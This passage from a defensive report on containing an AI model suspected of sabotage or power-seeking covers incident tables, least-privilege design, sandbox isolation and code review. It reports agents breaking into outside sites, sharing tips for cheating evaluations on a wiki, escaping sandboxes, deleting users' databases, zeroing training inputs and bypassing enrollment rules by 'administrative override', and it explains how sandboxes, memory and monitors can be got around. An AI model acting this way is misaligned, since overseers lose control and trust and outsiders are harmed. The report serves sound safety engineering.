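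Another reviewer would choose different numbers, and the totals aren't precise enough to rank tools or permissions with similar scores. For a model that has shown power-seeking, the removal order is the same as the order by total score, because two of the four criteria concern reaching outward and gaining access. A developer that used only the totals would therefore do reasonably well against a power-seeking model, but would leave a model that sabotages its work with the permission it needs most.

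### The ranking against the incidents of 2026

A ranking like this should be consistent with past incidents. One way to test it is to identify which tool or permission the agent needed in each disclosed incident.

In several incidents, the first thing to remove is the internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. The connection was harmful because it let the agents post to the wiki; reading it would have done no harm.

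In October, an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs got out of hand, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article relaying BleepingComputer. The company asked agents for the official answers to math problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the math benchmark involved, for administrator credentials and private logs. In three hours, Epoch counted 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up. The researchers then substituted a local copy of the site but left the connection to the real one open, and some agents recognized the swap, found the real server and reconnected. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm.

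Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that the UK AI Security Institute's agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did harm through a different kind of access when it deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Cutting the model off from the rest of the internet would not have prevented the deletions.

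| Incident | Affordance without which the harm could not have happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organizations (disclosed July) | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal (June) | Web requests to outside sites | Information Age |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | A shared package server with a route to the internet | Axios |
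| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki (reported September) | Ability to post to an outside site | SiliconANGLE |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website (October) | Web requests to outside sites | AndreyEx |
| Agents act without authorization in UK government tests | Live internet access | Cross |
| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access (September) | An outbound route left by a configuration error | The Insider |
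| Anthropic agents exploit websites, and one sends police a false murder report (reported October) | Live internet access | UA.News |
| Long-running OpenAI model enters its user's other machines | Ability to log in to those machines | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files and databases (July) | Permission to delete | OECD |

Outbound access was necessary in eight of the ten cases. That supports ranking it near the top, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because disclosed cases favor harm to outsiders, which an agent can't cause without some outward route. Outsiders notice when an agent damages their systems, and they complain, publish or call a minister. When an agent quietly spoils an experiment inside its own company, the people harmed would not go to the press. Code execution is missing from the middle column because the table names only one affordance per incident, although several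 of these agents surely ran code.

The sample is small as well as lopsided. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such cases when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which points out that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has found. If so, the other labs' lists are probably incomplete too. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were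 investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September.

The published record also depends on which developers are willing to report incidents. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. This difference reflects Anthropic's reporting more than its models' behavior. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. Sabotage of internal work is that kind of misalignment, so it may be underreported. A developer that has caught a model tampering with files should therefore remove its write access early, even though only one of the ten incidents in the table depended on write access.

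## Applying least privilege to a program that is itself suspected

After removing the tools it considers most dangerous, a developer has to decide how much the flagged model may do with the rest. Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs to do its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on protecting information in multi-user computers, presented it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents. A developer that applies it to a flagged model suspects the program itself, so some of the protection may not carry over.

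### The 1975 rule and its companions

*Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends, 2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also expected it to reduce the ways privileged programs could affect one another, which would make misuse of a privilege less likely.

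The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives the example of an airline booking system. A reservation agent might be authorized to make reservations, but to cancel them only for people whose names he can supply. This restricts whose bookings he can cancel as well as the kinds of action he can take.

Several other principles from the paper help with a flagged model. One is refusal by default, which Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarizes as basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The developer lists what the model may do and refuses everything else. OpenAI did this when it cut off its research sandboxes in July and then restored access piece by piece.

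Another principle is complete mediation, which means the system checks every access to every object. The developer may discover a flagged model's bad behavior while a session is running, so a check at the start of the session is not enough. If the software checks each call, a new restriction takes effect at the next call.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one. Shostack + Friends (2005) quote the paper's comparison with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the box. For a flagged model, one of the keys should be held by a person or by a program the model can't influence, not by a second copy of the model.

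Wagner also lists the principle of sharing as few subsystems as possible. OpenAI's package server was one such subsystem.

The term "confinement," from Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, fits a flagged model even better. It means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing the data. The data's owner wants the program's help without having to trust it, and a developer that keeps a flagged model running is in roughly the same position.

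### The confused deputy

A program with few permissions can sometimes get one with more permissions to act for it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in the compiler's own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the place to put the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

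The compiler needed its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare could have narrowed the compiler's permission to the statistics file alone. That would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the destination for the debugging output.

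Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

Writers on agent security usually treat the agent as the deputy. Iyer and Babu call agents confused deputies "by construction", because they hold permissions while acting on text that an attacker may have written. But a flagged model can also be in the Tymshare user's position, where the deputy is a more powerful program. In the simulated laboratory, the deputy was the training job, which loaded whatever file the agent had put in its folder.

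Besides checking the flagged model's own permissions, a reviewer has to find the programs that accept file names, web addresses or requests from the model, and make sure that they don't use their own broader permissions on its behalf.

### One tool call at five levels

A developer can apply least privilege to an agent at five levels: which tools it can see, whether it may make a particular call now, which arguments the call may carry (the details the model fills in, such as a file name), what data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues for deciding permission at each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start is little evidence that a later action is acceptable.

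Suppose the lead in the simulated laboratory lets the flagged agent keep preparing training runs, and the agent's next step is to submit an input file to the training job.

For this step, the software shows the agent one tool that reads the approved files and one that submits a file to the job, but no shell or general tool for writing files. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which one component plans a task and another carries it out. If the plan is to add up some costs and email the total, the second component has only a calculator during the first step and gets the email tool afterwards. The planner may need no tools.

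The software has to refuse any call to a tool that isn't on the current list. Hiding the tool isn't enough, because a model could guess its name or remember it from earlier in the session.

When the agent asks to submit the file, the software checks that the lead has approved this run and hasn't withdrawn her approval. It has to read the approval from somewhere the agent can't write to. If the lead approves runs by posting in a channel, and the agent can post there under her name or edit her messages, the agent can approve its own work.

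**Which arguments the call may carry.** The agent in the simulation replaced the approved input with zeros. If it did that here, its call would pass the first two checks, because it would be using the right tool for an approved run. The software can prevent the swap by accepting only the ID of an approved file and fetching the contents itself from storage that the agent can't change. The ID works much like Hardy's ticket. Or the agent could supply the file, and the software could compare the file's digest, a short code computed from the contents, with that of the approved version.

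Tool arguments written in ordinary language are much harder to check. Software can check that an email goes to an approved address, but it can't reliably tell whether the message is misleading.

The software should return only a run number and a status, which are enough to show the agent whether the job accepted the file. The agent doesn't need the job's full log, which might show the names of other machines, the locations of other files or a password that somebody printed by mistake.

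In ordinary agent security, developers filter the data returned to an agent to protect it from an attacker's instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design in which a separate, quarantined model reads an untrusted web page and passes on only data in a strict format. Developers can use the same kind of filter on a flagged model, but here the purpose is to limit what the model learns about its surroundings.

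Suppose a flagged agent starts a sub-agent to check a file's format. The sub-agent should get permission to read only that file, and should lose that permission when the parent's ends. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as one agent passes it to another. Many systems could easily get this wrong by giving every new agent a standard set of tools. The flagged agent could then regain the shell it had lost by starting a sub-agent that has one.

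The lead has to set up all five checks for a single kind of call. The third check would have stopped the sabotage that happened in the simulation, and it requires her to know more about the job than the other checks do.

### What the studies assumed about the model

Iyer and Babu tested the first two levels. At each step, their software shows the agent only tools on a path to its goal and withholds a risky tool until there is trusted evidence that someone has authorized its use. They built 182 tasks around 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. They then planted instructions in emails and files telling the agent to use such a tool.

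The first test used a simple program in place of a language model. The program obeyed every planted instruction when the required tool was visible. With all 100 tools visible, the attack always succeeded. Showing only the tools needed for the next step reduced the success rate to 25%, and also requiring authorization reduced it to zero. The attack had the same success rates against seven language models tested under the last two arrangements.

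The 25% matches the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut (20 of 80), so it doesn't indicate how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The zero is more informative because it didn't depend on the agent declining to do anything, so it is relevant to a model that may not cooperate.

But the obedient program is only a partial stand-in for a flagged model, because it did what the planted text told it and didn't look for another way when that failed. Iyer and Babu also say that their method doesn't prevent bad tool arguments or the misuse of a tool after authorization, so an agent with approval to submit a file could still submit zeros. When they let the planted text forge the authorization, the success rate went back up to 25%. Before relying on this kind of system, a developer should therefore check whether the flagged model can write to anywhere approvals are stored.

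Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, cover the connections between agents as well as individual tool calls. Their system, SEAGENT, labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information moves among them. It then applies fixed rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user. None of the benchmark attacks succeeded against SEAGENT, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it.

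Ji and colleagues assume, however, that agents don't exceed their permissions "unless prompted by external adversarial input". A developer can't assume this about a flagged model. SEAGENT might still stop such a model, since its rules apply regardless of why the agent makes a call. But someone has to write rules that anticipate harmful actions by the agent itself, and the tests involved attacks from outside it.

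In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, published in June 2026, Yang, Bu and colleagues tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with modest permissions and three with broader ones. Any one of the six could complete the task alone, and the model was authorized to use them all, so only its own judgment restrained it. The researchers made each modest tool fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the model tried it. They counted a model as over-privileged if it used a broader tool before trying all three modest ones.

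Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5. In one task, the even smaller Qwen3-4B had to enroll a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrollment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry. The model instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed the university's enrollment rules, then told the user it had enrolled the student "via administrative override".

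Over-privileged choices became much more common after tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only five tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one narrower tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. About nine in ten of its over-privileged choices therefore followed an error. A flagged model may respond similarly when a developer restricts it, because it may treat a refused call as another failure. The errors in the test were temporary faults rather than refusals, so this evidence is indirect, but it fits OpenAI's experience with the long-running model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox.

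Safety training didn't reliably make models more careful with permissions on harmless requests either. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Scores for harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5% for one model and from 41.9% to 6.7% for the other. But the first model's use of unnecessarily broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

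Nothing in these tests suggests that the models meant any harm. They sought broader access to finish ordinary tasks, and a model with some other reason to want it would presumably seek it at least as readily. None of the three studies tested whether restrictions could contain a model already known to sabotage or deceive, which is the evidence a developer would most like to have.

### Enforcement outside the model

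Least privilege works best on a suspected model when ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot influence the result. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model makes a poor enforcer. Traditional security depends on a small set of components that behave predictably, such as the part of an operating system that decides whether a program may open a file. A language model's output can vary for the same input, and nobody can prove that the model will always apply a rule correctly.

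If a checker correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A persistent model would probably do better, because it can learn from each refusal.

A language model may still be useful as an extra check, for example to catch a suspicious message that no fixed rule would identify. But it shouldn't be able to grant access that the fixed rules deny.

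Least privilege is weakest when it is only an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer tools with fewer permissions, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same level before moving up. These instructions reduced the use of higher-permission tools, but less so once the lower-permission tools had started to fail. Training models to respect least privilege worked better. It reduced the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used a tool with more permissions than it needed from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

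For an ordinary agent, an instruction not to use certain permissions is easy to add and worth including. For a flagged model, the instruction depends on a model already under suspicion to restrict itself. It also reveals which permissions the overseers are worried about, so a developer might reasonably leave it out and rely on the software to enforce the restriction.

Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its job requires, but those permissions may be enough for sabotage, even when they are enforced from outside the agent. An agent that fixes bugs must be able to propose code changes, and any of those changes could contain a deliberate flaw. Trimming permissions further can't solve this problem, but the developer can have a person review every change or give the agent a different job.

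### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Giving a program the least access its task needs requires knowing what the task needs. This is often possible with conventional software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it requires. An agent's task may be a sentence that a user has just typed, so its developer may not be able to list the permissions in advance.

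In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and it should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to post anything, so its permissions should change. The software could clear the agent's memory of the session and work out new permissions from the new request, but the agent would lose information it might need. With a flagged model, a developer may be happy to accept that loss, because it also removes anything the model had learned about its surroundings that it could misuse.

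Ji and colleagues formally define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed to carry out the user's request, but they acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend having the agent write a complete plan before it starts, which makes the task more predictable. The software can then grant access for each step and refuse anything that isn't in the plan. Their main concern is hostile text that the agent reads while working, which can't add steps to a plan that is already fixed. This protection assumes that the planner is trustworthy. A flagged model could include a harmful step in the original plan, and "copy the input file to the training folder" would look normal there. A person should therefore review the plan, or the developer should have a different model write it. Because the plan is fixed, somebody has to approve a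 new one or abandon the task if a step turns out to be impossible.

When the developer misjudges what a task needs, the software blocks actions that it should allow. Iyer and Babu measured this effect by varying how strongly their system avoided risky tools. At its normal setting, the system completed every task. At a lower setting, it kept selecting a short route through a risky tool that it then withheld, so it failed half of the tasks that required authorization, and overall success dropped to 89%. The lower setting prevented no more attacks than the normal one.

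Ji and colleagues report larger performance losses for IsolateGPT, an earlier system that confines each tool to its own compartment. Its task success rate dropped by up to 34%, and its false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flagged, reached 20% on tasks involving several tools. They were promoting a competing system, so I would treat these figures with some caution, but losses that large would be hard for most teams to ignore.

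Wrong refusals also create risks. Staff who keep seeing legitimate work fail will be tempted to grant broad permissions to stop the failures. A model that can't finish its task may look for another way, as OpenAI's agent did when it attacked the package server to get files for a spreadsheet. If the task was impossible, investigators have trouble telling whether the model was trying to escape or only trying to follow its instructions.

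A developer should still accept more wrongly refused access requests from a flagged model than from an ordinary one, because a wrong approval could do much more harm. The developer can reduce these errors by giving the model a few narrow, repetitive tasks and learning from earlier runs what access they require. Open-ended research is a bad choice, since almost any request for access could be legitimate.

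### Copies that pool their permissions

Each copy of a model may have only the permissions its task requires while the copies together have far more. Ji and colleagues describe the same problem on Android phones. One app can read a user's email credentials but can't use the internet. If it passes the credentials to a second app that can use the internet but isn't allowed to read them, the second app can send them anywhere.

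Copies of a flagged model may be especially good at exchanging information, because they could recognize each other's messages. If two copies can communicate, even by an unintended route, a reviewer should treat them as a single agent with the permissions of both.

That standard is hard to meet because the runs may have different tasks and owners, and there may be no complete list of everything they can reach. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Until someone solves it, a developer could put all copies of the flagged model in one group with a single set of permissions. For example, if any copy works with private code, no copy can use an outside service. This rule will block some harmless combinations, but one person can check it, and it doesn't depend on keeping the copies apart.

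### Tools that can do almost anything

The five levels work well for a tool with a narrow purpose but badly for a shell, which can stand in for most other tools. A developer can try to check the arguments, but a command can run a file whose contents the check doesn't cover, and there are too many ways to write a harmful command to list them all.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks is almost meaningless, since a click at the same place on the screen might open a page or delete an account. The ceLLMate system therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, which show more clearly what the agent is doing. The equivalent for a shell is to restrict a command's effects on files, other programs and the network, regardless of how the command is worded.

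The other option is to replace the shell with several narrower tools. A coding agent might get one that searches the code, one that edits a file in a separate copy, and one that runs the tests. Tests are programs, so an agent that can edit and run them can again run arbitrary commands, as it could with the shell. A reviewer could easily approve all three tools without noticing this, because each looks harmless on its own.

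## Removing code execution and file writes

If checking commands doesn't make a shell safe, a developer can still decide how much code a flagged model may run, where that code runs, and which files to keep afterwards.

### Five levels of code execution

| Level | Work it permits | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | Reading code, explaining it, proposing changes as text | Misleading advice, and harmful code that someone else runs |
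| A few fixed functions | Routine steps such as formatting a file | Misuse of those functions or of the files they load |
| An interpreter that forgets everything after each call | Calculations, data analysis, short trial programs | Anything the isolation allows within one call |
| A disposable virtual machine | Building and testing a whole project over several hours | Long attempts to get out, and harm through whatever the developer keeps |
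| A persistent workspace | Projects that last days or weeks | Leaving files, programs or messages for later runs |

Fixed functions are safe only if the model can pass them values but not programs. Letting a model start an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, lets it do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had pre-approved some shell commands. Many of their rules covered an interpreter such as Python, and Anthropic considers approving an interpreter essentially the same as approving every command.

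Resetting the interpreter after each call prevents the model from leaving a program running or a file behind. But the model can still copy the output of one call from its conversation into the next, and so do a long job in pieces.

A virtual machine is a computer imitated by software, with its own operating system. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that starts one for each job and stops it after an hour by default. The agent can reach the outside only through a few channels that the host machine controls. Changes outside the project folder disappear when the job ends. Ghosh tested the system with scripted attacks, but not with a capable agent trying to escape.

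A persistent workspace is the riskiest option for a flagged model, because anything the model left there before the developer restricted it could affect later runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session even for ordinary agents, since one that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to another. After stopping everything, a developer would at first allow no code execution, then allow only as much as a job requires.

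### What each kind of isolation shares with its host

The model's code usually shares part of its machine with other programs. The largest shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. To open a file, for example, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a bug in one of them may let a program take over the whole machine.

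Process restrictions are the lightest form of isolation. The program uses the host's kernel as usual, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe such a sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a container on their workstation. They assume the host kernel is sound. According to the documentation for gVisor, a competing approach, a program under such restrictions is "only one system call away from host compromise".

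A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel, so one kernel bug can be enough for an escape. A configuration mistake can be enough too. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that leading models reliably escaped containers that had common configuration mistakes, so an ordinary container is a poor choice for a flagged model.

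gVisor is a user-space kernel, meaning that it does a kernel's work while running as an ordinary program. It stands between the model's code and the host's kernel, handles system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. According to its developers, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. The extra layer costs some speed. In a healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, reading files in sequence took about 20 to 40% longer, though this barely affected how fast the agents responded.

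A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and its code reaches the host only through the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and imitated devices such as disks. This shares less with the host, but the shared part can still contain bugs. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that supporting programs on the host often aren't sandboxed. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents, also warns that security depends on both the implementation and the type of isolation. For example, Ghosh's first version doesn't yet use an extra layer of confinement available for its virtual machines.

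A dedicated computer shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with other work. This helps protect against side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects on shared hardware, such as small differences in timing. gVisor relies on the host to prevent these attacks. A dedicated computer may still share a network, storage devices and staff with the rest of the company, and wiping it takes longer than deleting a virtual machine.

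The strength of the isolation depends on the shared part, because the model's code can attack only what it can send input to. A smaller, simpler shared part has fewer bugs to exploit. Stronger isolation need not slow an agent much. Wang and Zheng put the start-up time of a small virtual machine at about 100 milliseconds, while a single model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds in the healthcare deployment.

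Isolation does not protect files that the developer lets the model change. If the lead in the simulated laboratory had run her agent in a virtual machine with write access to the training job's folder, the agent could have replaced the input just as easily.

### Read-only files, scratch space and staging

Read-only access lets a model consult code or data without changing it. The model may still find passwords there, so Ghosh's system leaves known types of credential file out of the copy it gives the agent.

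A scratch area lets the model write files freely, and the software erases them all at the end of the run. Many programs need one because they create temporary files even when they only read data. Investigators should copy out whatever they need before the software erases it.

A staging area is a separate copy of the files where the model can do work that the developer may want to keep. A person or a separate process decides which changes reach the real files. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes an agent that can read and copy the original code repository but cannot write to it. A person fetches the agent's changes at the end of the day, so the agent never needs permission to write to the original.

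Ghosh's system applies more checks before it releases anything. The agent's changes are output as a patch, a list of the lines it added and removed. Software checks every file in the patch against a policy, then confirms that the real files haven't changed in the meantime. The operator must also explicitly approve changes to certain files, including those that control automated builds or the settings for the next run. A reviewer could easily miss a one-line change to such a file, even though it might determine what runs later and with which permissions.

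With these arrangements, the agent in the simulated laboratory would have had read-only access to the approved input and a scratch area for its calculations. It could have put a file of zeros in the staging area, but someone would have had to release it.

### Less obvious ways to write

A model that has lost its file-writing tool may still be able to store information, because many agents save notes from one session and load them into later ones. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the app's saved memories. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. A flagged model could write harmful notes without an outside attacker, so its developer should quarantine its existing memory along with its files.

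An agent's settings can also outlast a session. Christodorescu and colleagues describe Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run automatically. The developer has to keep such settings where the agent can't change them.

Caches and installed packages can store code that other jobs run. A build system may save a compiled program so that later jobs don't have to recompile it. If the flagged model can alter the saved copy, those jobs may run the altered version. Similarly, a package the model installs in a shared environment can run whenever another program loads it. Giving each run its own cache and packages avoids this but means repeating some work.

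Logs are harder to deal with because the developer wants a record of what the model did, but that record may contain text the model chose, and another agent may read it, such as one used to summarize the logs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from 2026, describes a similar problem after an internal security exercise. Staff shared a working malicious prompt on the company's Slack before someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They then added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked it up.

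A developer can look for routes like these by comparing the system before and after a harmless run. If something has changed and a later run can see it, the model might be able to leave data there.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

According to Anthropic, its chat service, Claude.ai, runs the model's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The code can't reach the user's own files, which limits the harm it can do but also makes it less useful.

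Claude Code runs on the user's computer and needs access to files and a shell. At launch, it could read freely but asked before writing, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added process restrictions that let the agent write inside its workspace but blocked the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

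Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, designed for people who may not be able to judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user's stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork can treat a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Blocking deletion would prevent some accidents, but it protects only weakly against sabotage if the agent can still overwrite a file with zeros.

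At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, including the software that passes the model's requests to its tools. Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent software out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out add-on tools that run on the user's computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside.

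Anthropic judged that moving the agent software out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. A developer whose model has been flagged should be less comfortable with this design. The model could get an add-on that runs with the user's permissions to misuse them on its behalf (a "confused deputy"), and the virtual machine wouldn't prevent this. The developer would have to restrict every program outside the virtual machine that acts on the model's requests, or move the whole agent back inside.

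The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Ghosh's system similarly misses some of what programs do inside the virtual machine, because it records only what crosses the boundary. He chose this design because code inside the virtual machine could disable or deceive a monitor running beside it.

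Anthropic found that established isolation software worked, while parts that the company built itself failed. One of those parts was a proxy, a program that filters network traffic. It checked that data was going to Anthropic's service but not whose account would receive it, so an attacker could get Claude to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed the proxy to accept only requests that carried the session's own token. A developer restricting a model in a hurry should prefer well-tested software to new software.

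Anthropic's containment record comes mostly from ordinary use and outside attackers. Anthropic had seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Its containment has therefore been tested less against a model that keeps trying to escape.

### When someone else runs the code

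Developers usually ask a model for code that somebody will run, so a model that has shown a tendency to sabotage can still do harm after losing the ability to run code itself. It might write a flaw that does nothing during its session but takes effect a week later on a build server or a customer's computer, with permissions the model never had.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed code to run before the user agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, the user only had to open the project folder, and the agent would read a settings file at startup and run a command from it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the agent wait for the user's agreement before processing such files. The reports concerned outside attackers, but a flagged model with write access to a repository could leave a similar file for the next developer.

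Ghosh observes that code an agent wrote "runs wherever it is run", so his example workflow splits permissions among three jobs. The first runs the agent in its sandbox. The second runs the agent's code, including any tests, and holds no secrets. The third can change the repository but runs none of the code in it. A malicious test therefore could not steal secrets or change the repository. This protects the build process, but once someone accepts the change, the code runs with the product's normal permissions.

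Ordinary models also seem less likely to reject bad code than to refuse dangerous commands. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes RedCode, a benchmark that tested 19 models on more than 4,000 cases. Agents refused risky operating-system actions more readily than they rejected subtly buggy code. The benchmark didn't test deliberate sabotage, but a developer that removes a model's shell and keeps it writing code may leave it able to do the kind of harm it is less likely to refuse.

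### Reviewing code from a suspected saboteur

A person should read the whole change, including the tests, build files and settings, before anyone runs it outside a sandbox. The reviewer can't rely on the model's explanation or on tests it wrote. Small changes are easier to check. The reviewer should reject anything the task didn't require and any compiled files that nobody can read. A model from another developer can serve as an extra check.

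People can be very bad at noticing a dangerous command among many permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission requests each tester saw with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model checks each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

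Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Approving commands also differs from reviewing code. A reviewer who knows the model is under suspicion should be more alert than these testers were, but a subtle flaw in a long change is probably much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely harmless but disliked by users. Even so, the gap suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, which favors one careful review of staged changes over many separate approvals along the way.

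Auto mode can't replace that review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to evade it, and Anthropic's repairs reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

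A more basic limitation in guarding against sabotage is that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because people can review those through version control. Auto mode checks a harmful program if the agent writes it to a file and then tries to run it, but if a colleague runs the file next week, the only protection is whatever review took place in between. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

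The developer should give a coding job to a different model when a hidden flaw would cause serious harm and nobody can check the result independently. The flagged model can still do work that is easy to verify, such as finding a bug that a person then confirms and fixes.

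## Cutting network access, credentials and outside services

Even work that is easy to verify, such as finding a bug, may seem to require network access. The model might use it to read documentation, install a package or search for other reports of the same error. Isolating the model's code in a virtual machine doesn't settle how much access to allow, because the model can still act on other people's computers through an open connection.

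### Four kinds of network access

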